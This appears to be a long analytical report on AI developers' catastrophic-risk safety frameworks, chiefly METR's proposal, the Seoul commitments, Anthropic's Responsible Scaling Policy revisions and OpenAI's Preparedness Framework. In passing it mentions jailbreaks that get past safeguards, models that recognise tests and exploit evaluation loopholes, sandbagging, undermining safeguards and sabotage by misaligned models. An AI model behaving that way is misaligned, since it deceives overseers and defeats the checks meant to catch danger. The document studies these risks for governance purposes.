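# Catastrophic-risk safety frameworks of AI developers: what they cover, how they relate to other safety work, and how outsiders can check them

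## What these frameworks are and how they began

A safety framework is an AI developer's published protocol for finding, judging and reducing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Catastrophic risk here means risk of the most severe harms, such as mass death. The developer names the dangerous abilities it tests for, the safeguards it will have ready if a model has them, and the people who decide whether the model goes into use. Anthropic (which makes Claude) calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI (ChatGPT) calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind (Gemini) calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Nine other companies had published comparable documents by December 2025. All of these frameworks date from September 2023 or later.

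### The if-then commitment

Most of the frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer on the idea, and its long worked example, on chemical and biological weapons, shows how many separate judgements go into one commitment.

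The chain starts with a threat model, a specific account of who or what could cause the harm with the AI model, and by which steps. For example, only a small share of people have the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer also want to use that expertise. An AI model that could coach a novice through the work, answering questions and looking at photographs of the project, would remove the protection this scarcity provides.

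The developer uses the threat model to define a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. In the primer's example, a model reaches the threshold when it can advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, this actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a substantial chance is one above, say, 10 percent. Even the notes do not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

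Testing whether a model has reached the threshold is harder than describing the threshold. Testers want to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group only the equipment, and count how many in each group built and released the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel to learn where novices most need help. Laboratory studies are slow and expensive, so in 2024 most testers relied on much simpler tests, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding a weapons project, so a model that does badly on these tests is probably a long way from the threshold,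 but a good score shows only that a harder test is needed.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that people might misuse the models to help create biological weapons. Thresholds have tended to take effect in this way, when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability rather than when it has found one.

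A test result also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that looks harmless may do much better with other prompts, some extra training or access to tools, so the primer recommends giving experienced researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they can. Tests also overstate ability when a model merely repeats solutions from its training data. Because no test is conclusive, a developer can leave a buffer and act when results suggest that the threshold is near. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

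Deployment safeguards are measures against misuse of a model in service, such as training it to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, access rules and account monitoring. No single measure is reliable, so developers layer them. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Security safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft or tampering. Deployment safeguards depend on this protection, because anyone who holds the weights, whether stolen or published by the developer, can undo the refusal training. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, set out five security levels, graded by the strength of the attacker that a developer could hold off. According to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, level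 1 covers amateurs, level 3 covers cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 5 covers a state that has made the developer its priority target.

Once safeguards are in place, someone has to judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains. One method is red teaming, in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to get dangerous help from the model and approves the safeguards only if it can't. A developer can also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company then decides whether to release the model. Of the three detailed policies that existed in 2024, two provided for involving the board or the wider staff in key decisions, and both mentioned an intention to commission outside audits.

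The promise restricts a developer only when its safeguards are not ready. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, described two such cases in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal that the frameworks grew out of. If a developer cannot stop users from getting help with weapons, METR says it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot protect the weights should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough. The example in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace primer is stricter as written, because a developer without adequate safeguards should not even store the model. In practice, that probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

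A developer's promise to pause is much weaker if it counts only marginal risk, the risk its model adds given the risk that other developers' models already pose. If a rival has already released a comparable model with no safeguards, the residual risk of a second such model may be high while its marginal risk is small, because an attacker can use the rival's model anyway. In 2023, METR allowed for a demanding exception to pausing. A developer might in some scenarios continue if it thought others' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted every other remedy, including lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. A year later, a primer from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace outlined a shorter exception, under which a developer may stop complying if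 someone outside the system is close to building more capable models. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases with conditions that depend on competitors. These changes seem much more permissive than METR's exception, which required a developer to disclose the danger.

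### From METR's proposal to the Seoul summit

METR still went by the name ARC Evals when it published its proposal on 26 September 2023. A good policy, in its view, had five components:

- limits, the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe;
- protections, the measures that current abilities require;
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warnings;
- response, including readiness to pause;
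- accountability, so that outsiders can tell whether the developer keeps its word.

The argument for the scheme was as much political as technical. People who feared catastrophe and people who found that fear premature could both support it, because it would halt development if dangerous abilities appeared and otherwise require only some spending on tests.

METR warned that the science of such tests was very new and might yield either missed warnings or constant false alarms, and that voluntary promises would not contain the risk. A month after publication, METR revised its text because readers worried that the text would seem to offer these policies as a substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a substitute for an immediate global one. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace primer, whose author had worked with METR on the original idea, later acknowledged that developers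 may be preparing for the wrong risks, but argued that many threat models call for the same safeguards. That argument is fair for strong security around model weights, which would probably help against dangers nobody has thought of yet, but less convincing for a classifier that screens questions about pathogens.

Anthropic had adopted its first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared. The policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. OpenAI published a beta version of its framework on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit, by which time three companies had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier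 AI Safety Policies* (2024).

At that summit, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured a similar pledge from sixteen companies. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the AI Action Summit in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

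AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, contains eight numbered undertakings. The companies would assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain how they chose them. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that residual risks would stay below the thresholds, and in the extreme they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They would report publicly on all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate. The UK government's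 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that countries at Seoul agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to be discussed before the French summit.

The latest full count of published frameworks, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), dates from December 2025 and names twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Four companies had joined the Seoul pledge after the summit, bringing the total to twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with nothing published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

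The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 they and fifteen other companies signed a Chinese set, described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The signatories promised to assess models' safety before release and test them throughout their lives. The Chinese document closest to a Western framework is a template for developers to adopt, proposed in July 2025 by the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

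### What the frameworks have in common

In the same December 2025 comparison METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | none |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Provision for updates | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
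| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Every company's framework includes some protective measures, some oversight and a procedure for revision, which is roughly what any corporate policy would have. Fewer include the elements that make the promise conditional, and the least common element is elicitation, without which a test result means little. Including an element also doesn't show much about how strong it is. For example, xAI counts as having thresholds, but one of them is a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model lies under pressure. The comparison also goes out of date quickly. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy,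 but METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced that version with 3.0 in February 2026, reached 3.3 in May and has since moved on to 3.4.

The frameworks tend to cover the same few dangers. According to METR's list of threat models, eleven of the twelve companies (all but Cohere) name chemical or biological weapons, and ten name cyberattacks, with Cohere covering malware. Six name automated AI research, in which models could speed up AI development by doing the work of expert researchers. A handful of frameworks cover loss of control, misalignment and autonomous replication under various headings, and two cover large-scale manipulation.

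The frameworks cover only some of the risks of general-purpose AI. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, which over 100 independent experts helped to guide, sorts these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The frameworks cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons from the first group and loss of control from the second. None of the twelve frameworks covers the systemic risks, which are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. According to the report, twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and most such risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

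### Three bodies of work inside a developer

A catastrophic-risk framework governs a few large decisions, mainly whether a developer may deploy a model and whether it may continue work on more capable ones. Definitions of catastrophic harm vary. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a framework, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Zhang and colleagues define it as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in losses. Under both definitions the harm is an event, so a developer can imagine it in advance, describe the model ability that would make it possible, and test for that ability.

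Societal impacts work deals with harms and changes across society, such as effects on jobs, elections, fairness and mental health. A related area is usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with a model, which developers enforce routinely and continuously. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts and of appeals, and that OpenAI reports regularly on the influence operations and phishing campaigns it has disrupted. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace primer argues that if-then commitments suit such harms badly, because risks that build up over many small incidents are hard to anticipate, and developers may do better to notice them and react. The Seoul text also treats societal risks separately, listing research on them among good practices rather than in its undertakings on thresholds. Even so, Cohere and Nvidia include unlawful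 discrimination in their frameworks, and Google DeepMind and Nvidia include manipulation.

Alignment research tries to make a model's goals and behavior match what its developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to match. Some of this research produces a model specification, a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. Outsiders can easily confuse it with a safety framework, which covers what the company does about its models' abilities. Anthropic's specification is the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training; OpenAI's Model Spec runs to about 28,000 words. METR counted alignment research among a framework's protective measures from the start, and suggested that for models able to copy themselves and acquire resources, assurance of alignment might eventually supplement strong security or even replace it. Alignment results can also serve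 as evidence under a framework. In the second version of its framework, Meta commits to publishing a specification that covers accepting shutdown and not seeking power coercively, and then reporting how well its models adhere to it.

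## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks and has revised it eight times. In every version up to May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and replaced it with published goals, regular reports on risk and a few pledges that depend on what competitors do. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

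### AI Safety Levels and the original promise

In the early versions, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level included a standard for deployment safeguards and one for security safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes two levels in some detail. ASL-2, the baseline for every model at the time, included usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, some automated detection, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and attempts by non-state attackers to steal the weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models they would apply to.

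Capability thresholds determined which level a model needed. A model needed both ASL-3 standards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. If it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, it needed ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Two higher thresholds, for substantially helping state weapons programmes and for dramatically speeding up AI development, called for at least ASL-4 security.

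Anthropic ran its full tests when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both makes a ninefold increase. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it, apply ASL-3 safeguards, and test again to confirm that ASL-4 was unnecessary. It first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, because it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

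Version 2.2 took effect in the same month. Its only change was to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few employees. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it first had to meet it.

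The promise also had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund describe how it widened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, a condition that ordinary competition could easily satisfy. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

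### The shortfalls of the first year

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls, which are listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline but said the extra time had produced better elicitation. Version 2.0, published with the review, extended the interval to six months. Testers had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy. Version 2.0 stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

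The other two shortfalls concerned the quality of the tests. Some lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one domain, the tests could not establish that the current model was a sixfold scale-up away from the threshold, the margin the policy called for. Anthropic said it could not yet predict such margins with confidence. Version 2.0 replaced both rules with more general ones, which required testers to match the effort they would expect from an adversary and to give informal estimates of what further scaling would do.

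Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. The late evaluations matter least. The missing elicitation matters much more, and it is the only case where the new rule may be harder to satisfy than the old one, since any serious adversary would try several times. Anthropic changed the rules on the deadline, the placeholder tasks and the sixfold margin so that the same conduct would probably have complied.

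The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the full sequence of revisions.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability thresholds and required safeguards; a threshold for AI research; ability to replicate autonomously now prompts more testing instead of stricter safeguards |
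| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two AI research thresholds instead of one; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
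| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; new rules on the coverage of Risk Reports and on redactions |

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3 has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic gives its own plan, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, and a more ambitious set of measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

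| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: significant help to people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a substitute for the few world-leading specialists, for weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Extend protections of that strength to more uses; warn policymakers about the most worrying pathways | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
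| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: systems with enough trust and access that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | Describe capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit such sabotage |
| Automated research: AI that could replace Anthropic's research staff or that doubles the pace of AI progress | Finish ambitious security projects; log and analyse all critical development work; assess alignment; improve red teaming; publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

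The strong argument is in effect a safety case. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It also says that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid. It still uses the term ASL-3 for protections already in place. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, which is the weakness of the new approach, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide.

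The more serious the danger, the further Anthropic's own plans fall short of what it recommends to the industry. It expects to keep meeting its recommendation on non-novel weapons, but says it can make no unilateral guarantee for automated research. Security commitments weakened the most. Version 2.2 required protection against state-level thieves at its higher thresholds, while version 3 includes that standard only in its recommendations to the industry. Williams and Freund also point out that the list no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons or cyber operations. Anthropic had previously kept cyber operations under assessment without setting a formal threshold.

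Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean more extreme harms than California law does. Its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents, and leaves other harms to its usage policy and societal impacts research.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to make a goal easier just because it could not reach it. The roadmap is meant to advance work that needs many departments and competes with commercial priorities. All full-time staff can see the unredacted version.

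One of Anthropic's goals was to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them, by 1 January 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had succeeded. It had compared an automated system with bounties that ran between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. This is strong evidence that the method works on biological weapons classifiers, although Anthropic designed and graded the comparison itself and had not yet published a detailed account.

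Other goals have gone less smoothly. Anthropic had planned a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. On 5 May 2026, ten days before the first phase was due, it moved the due date to 30 September to free resources for more general security improvements. In October it judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal, but noted that it had not focused on the physical controls.

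The main alignment goal had a deadline of 1 October 2026. Anthropic was to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution and to test its own alignment arguments thoroughly, for instance by seeing whether its methods could detect models that it had deliberately misaligned. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of former Roadmap targets, explains why the company retired the goal on 19 October. The data check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so Anthropic no longer runs it routinely, and the testing of its arguments had been less extensive than it intended. Anthropic is now reconsidering which goals are useful for alignment. In the meantime, the Roadmap has no dated alignment goal, even though misalignment is one of the policy's four thresholds.

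One of the remaining goals is to have, by 1 January 2027, comprehensive records of all critical AI development and AI systems that search those records for sabotage and other threats. Anthropic added two policy goals in October: a proposal on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies and a framework for governing the pace of AI development.

### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which accompanies a particular model, a Risk Report covers every model in public use on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or research automation than those in earlier reports. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this criterion. Between reports, Anthropic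 must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

For each threat model, the company has to present its evidence on what the models can do and tend to do, describe its safeguards, and estimate the residual risk. It must state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry. It also has to explain:

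- why it thinks the benefits justify the overall risk;
- where its practice has departed from what it described in the previous report;
- how it decided to use new models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable;
- which Roadmap goals it changed or missed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, spends more than sixty pages on misalignment alone and includes a review of that assessment by Claude.

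If Anthropic finds that the whole industry's models pose a high risk, but justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk (the risk its own models add), it must also compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This resembles the exception METR proposed in 2023, but Anthropic does not have to show that it has exhausted every other remedy.

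Anthropic must arrange an external review of all or part of a Risk Report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints members of the board, asks for one. This review may be public or private. Without a request from the Trust, Anthropic must arrange a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold, and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Reviewers then receive a version with only legally necessary redactions, and may publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential information. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

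METR reviewed two parts of the August report in the autumn. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms than these rules because Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not. For the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), Anthropic gave much more access and kept a right to redact non-public information.

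It is unclear whether the first of the two conditions, a model past the automated research threshold, now holds. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected of future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

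### Who decides

A designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, runs the policy. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, and interprets the policy where it is unclear. The officer and the chief executive normally make the final decision on a Risk Report and on any release that follows from it, then inform the board and the Trust. A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

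Staff can report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they must also be able to send it to a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. Anthropic also promises to protect people who report and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. Before version 3.4 of the policy, all staff with regular clearance received each Risk Report without redactions. They now receive a minimally redacted copy, and at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report.

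About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right. The Trust can demand an external review and veto the choice of reviewers. However, the board can change the policy, including its rules on reviews, without the Trust's consent, as long as it consults the Trust first.

### Pledges that depend on competitors

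Three commitments in an appendix depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will again delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

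None of these pledges would require a delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and it is also the one where a promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but its management would decide what to do, along with the board and the Trust if Anthropic relies on marginal risk. Anthropic also judges whether the evidence about competitors is clear enough, and it admits it will often lack the information to know.

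### The argument over version 3

In announcing version 3, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped in 2023 that the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as conditions for launching a model, and that other companies would copy it. It also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence that could persuade companies and governments to act together. Its last hope was that governments would be ready to help by the time models became so dangerous that no single company could provide the safeguards, and it did not list a long unilateral pause among its hopes.

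Anthropic thinks the policy worked reasonably well in two ways. It pushed the company to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds did not create a consensus about the risks, because test results were too ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this did not settle whether the risk was low or high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Government action was also slower than Anthropic had hoped. RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

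Anthropic concludes from this that developers face a collective-action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all of them do. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argues, the companies with the weakest protections will determine the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

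Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace primer on if-then commitments, led the work on version 3. Williams and Freund quote him as saying that the biggest change is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others dispute the word "implied" because they believe the commitment was stronger than that. Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a halt.

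Their first reaction to version 3 was fairly negative, but they became more favourable as they studied it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause in its policy and then used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, so they preferred an open explanation and better reporting. This argument is not fully convincing, because Anthropic can still justify a release by marginal risk under version 3 and so faces the same temptation, although it now has to publish its reasoning and get the board's approval.

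Williams and Freund are more critical of the company for dropping the promise. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act, whereas publishing a report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release will not have that effect. They worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding similar reports. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

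The disagreement about pausing is about whether governments and rivals would respond if a company stopped on ambiguous evidence. Anthropic has reason to doubt that they would, but no frontier developer had tried stopping on such evidence when version 3 appeared, so nobody could be very confident either way.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. Mowshowitz expects the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic, but sees flexibility as its fundamental design principle. The merits of version 3 do not resolve the complaint about reliance, since informative Risk Reports do not help someone who, for example, took a job at Anthropic because of the promise. The escape clause partly answers the complaint, but it was in a footnote,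 and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding.

The collective-action argument is persuasive for security against states, which one company probably cannot achieve alone while keeping pace with its rivals. It is much less persuasive as an explanation of why Anthropic gave up promises that were easier to keep. If a model could replace an entry-level researcher, version 2.2 required a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model had not reached that point but that ruling it out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the requirement. Risk Reports now cover many of the same topics, but Anthropic no longer has to conclude that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds. Williams and Freund suggest other relatively easy commitments that Anthropic could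 have made, such as minimum staffing for Roadmap goals or board approval for every model above a certain level of capability.

They also thought that Anthropic, by its own logic, should campaign harder for regulation, and the company has since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation including compulsory audits, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it down.

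In the same essay, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic did this voluntarily, nine months after giving up its promise to pause. Amodei describes the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. They have not yet led to a new version of the policy. Version 3.4, which was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, sets no conditions for ending a voluntary pause.

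## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of any model that reaches the highest threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026. OpenAI had no model at that threshold when it adopted version 2 of the framework on 15 April 2025. On 1 September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

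### Which risks OpenAI tracks

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law sets a much lower bar. OpenAI gives its closest attention to what it calls Tracked Categories, which are capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
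- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could reach the scale defined above;
- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people suffer the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

The three capabilities that qualify are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which the 2023 version covered. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*) found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing.

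The requirement that a risk be measurable is questionable, since a danger can be serious before anyone knows how to test for it. OpenAI partly makes up for this with five Research Categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and tests but sets no thresholds. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Some of them also affect the tracked risks. For example, if a model that has reached a threshold can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI's argument that the model is safe has to hold up despite that ability.

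### The High and Critical thresholds

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at Critical creates a new kind of threat.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention |
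| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal |
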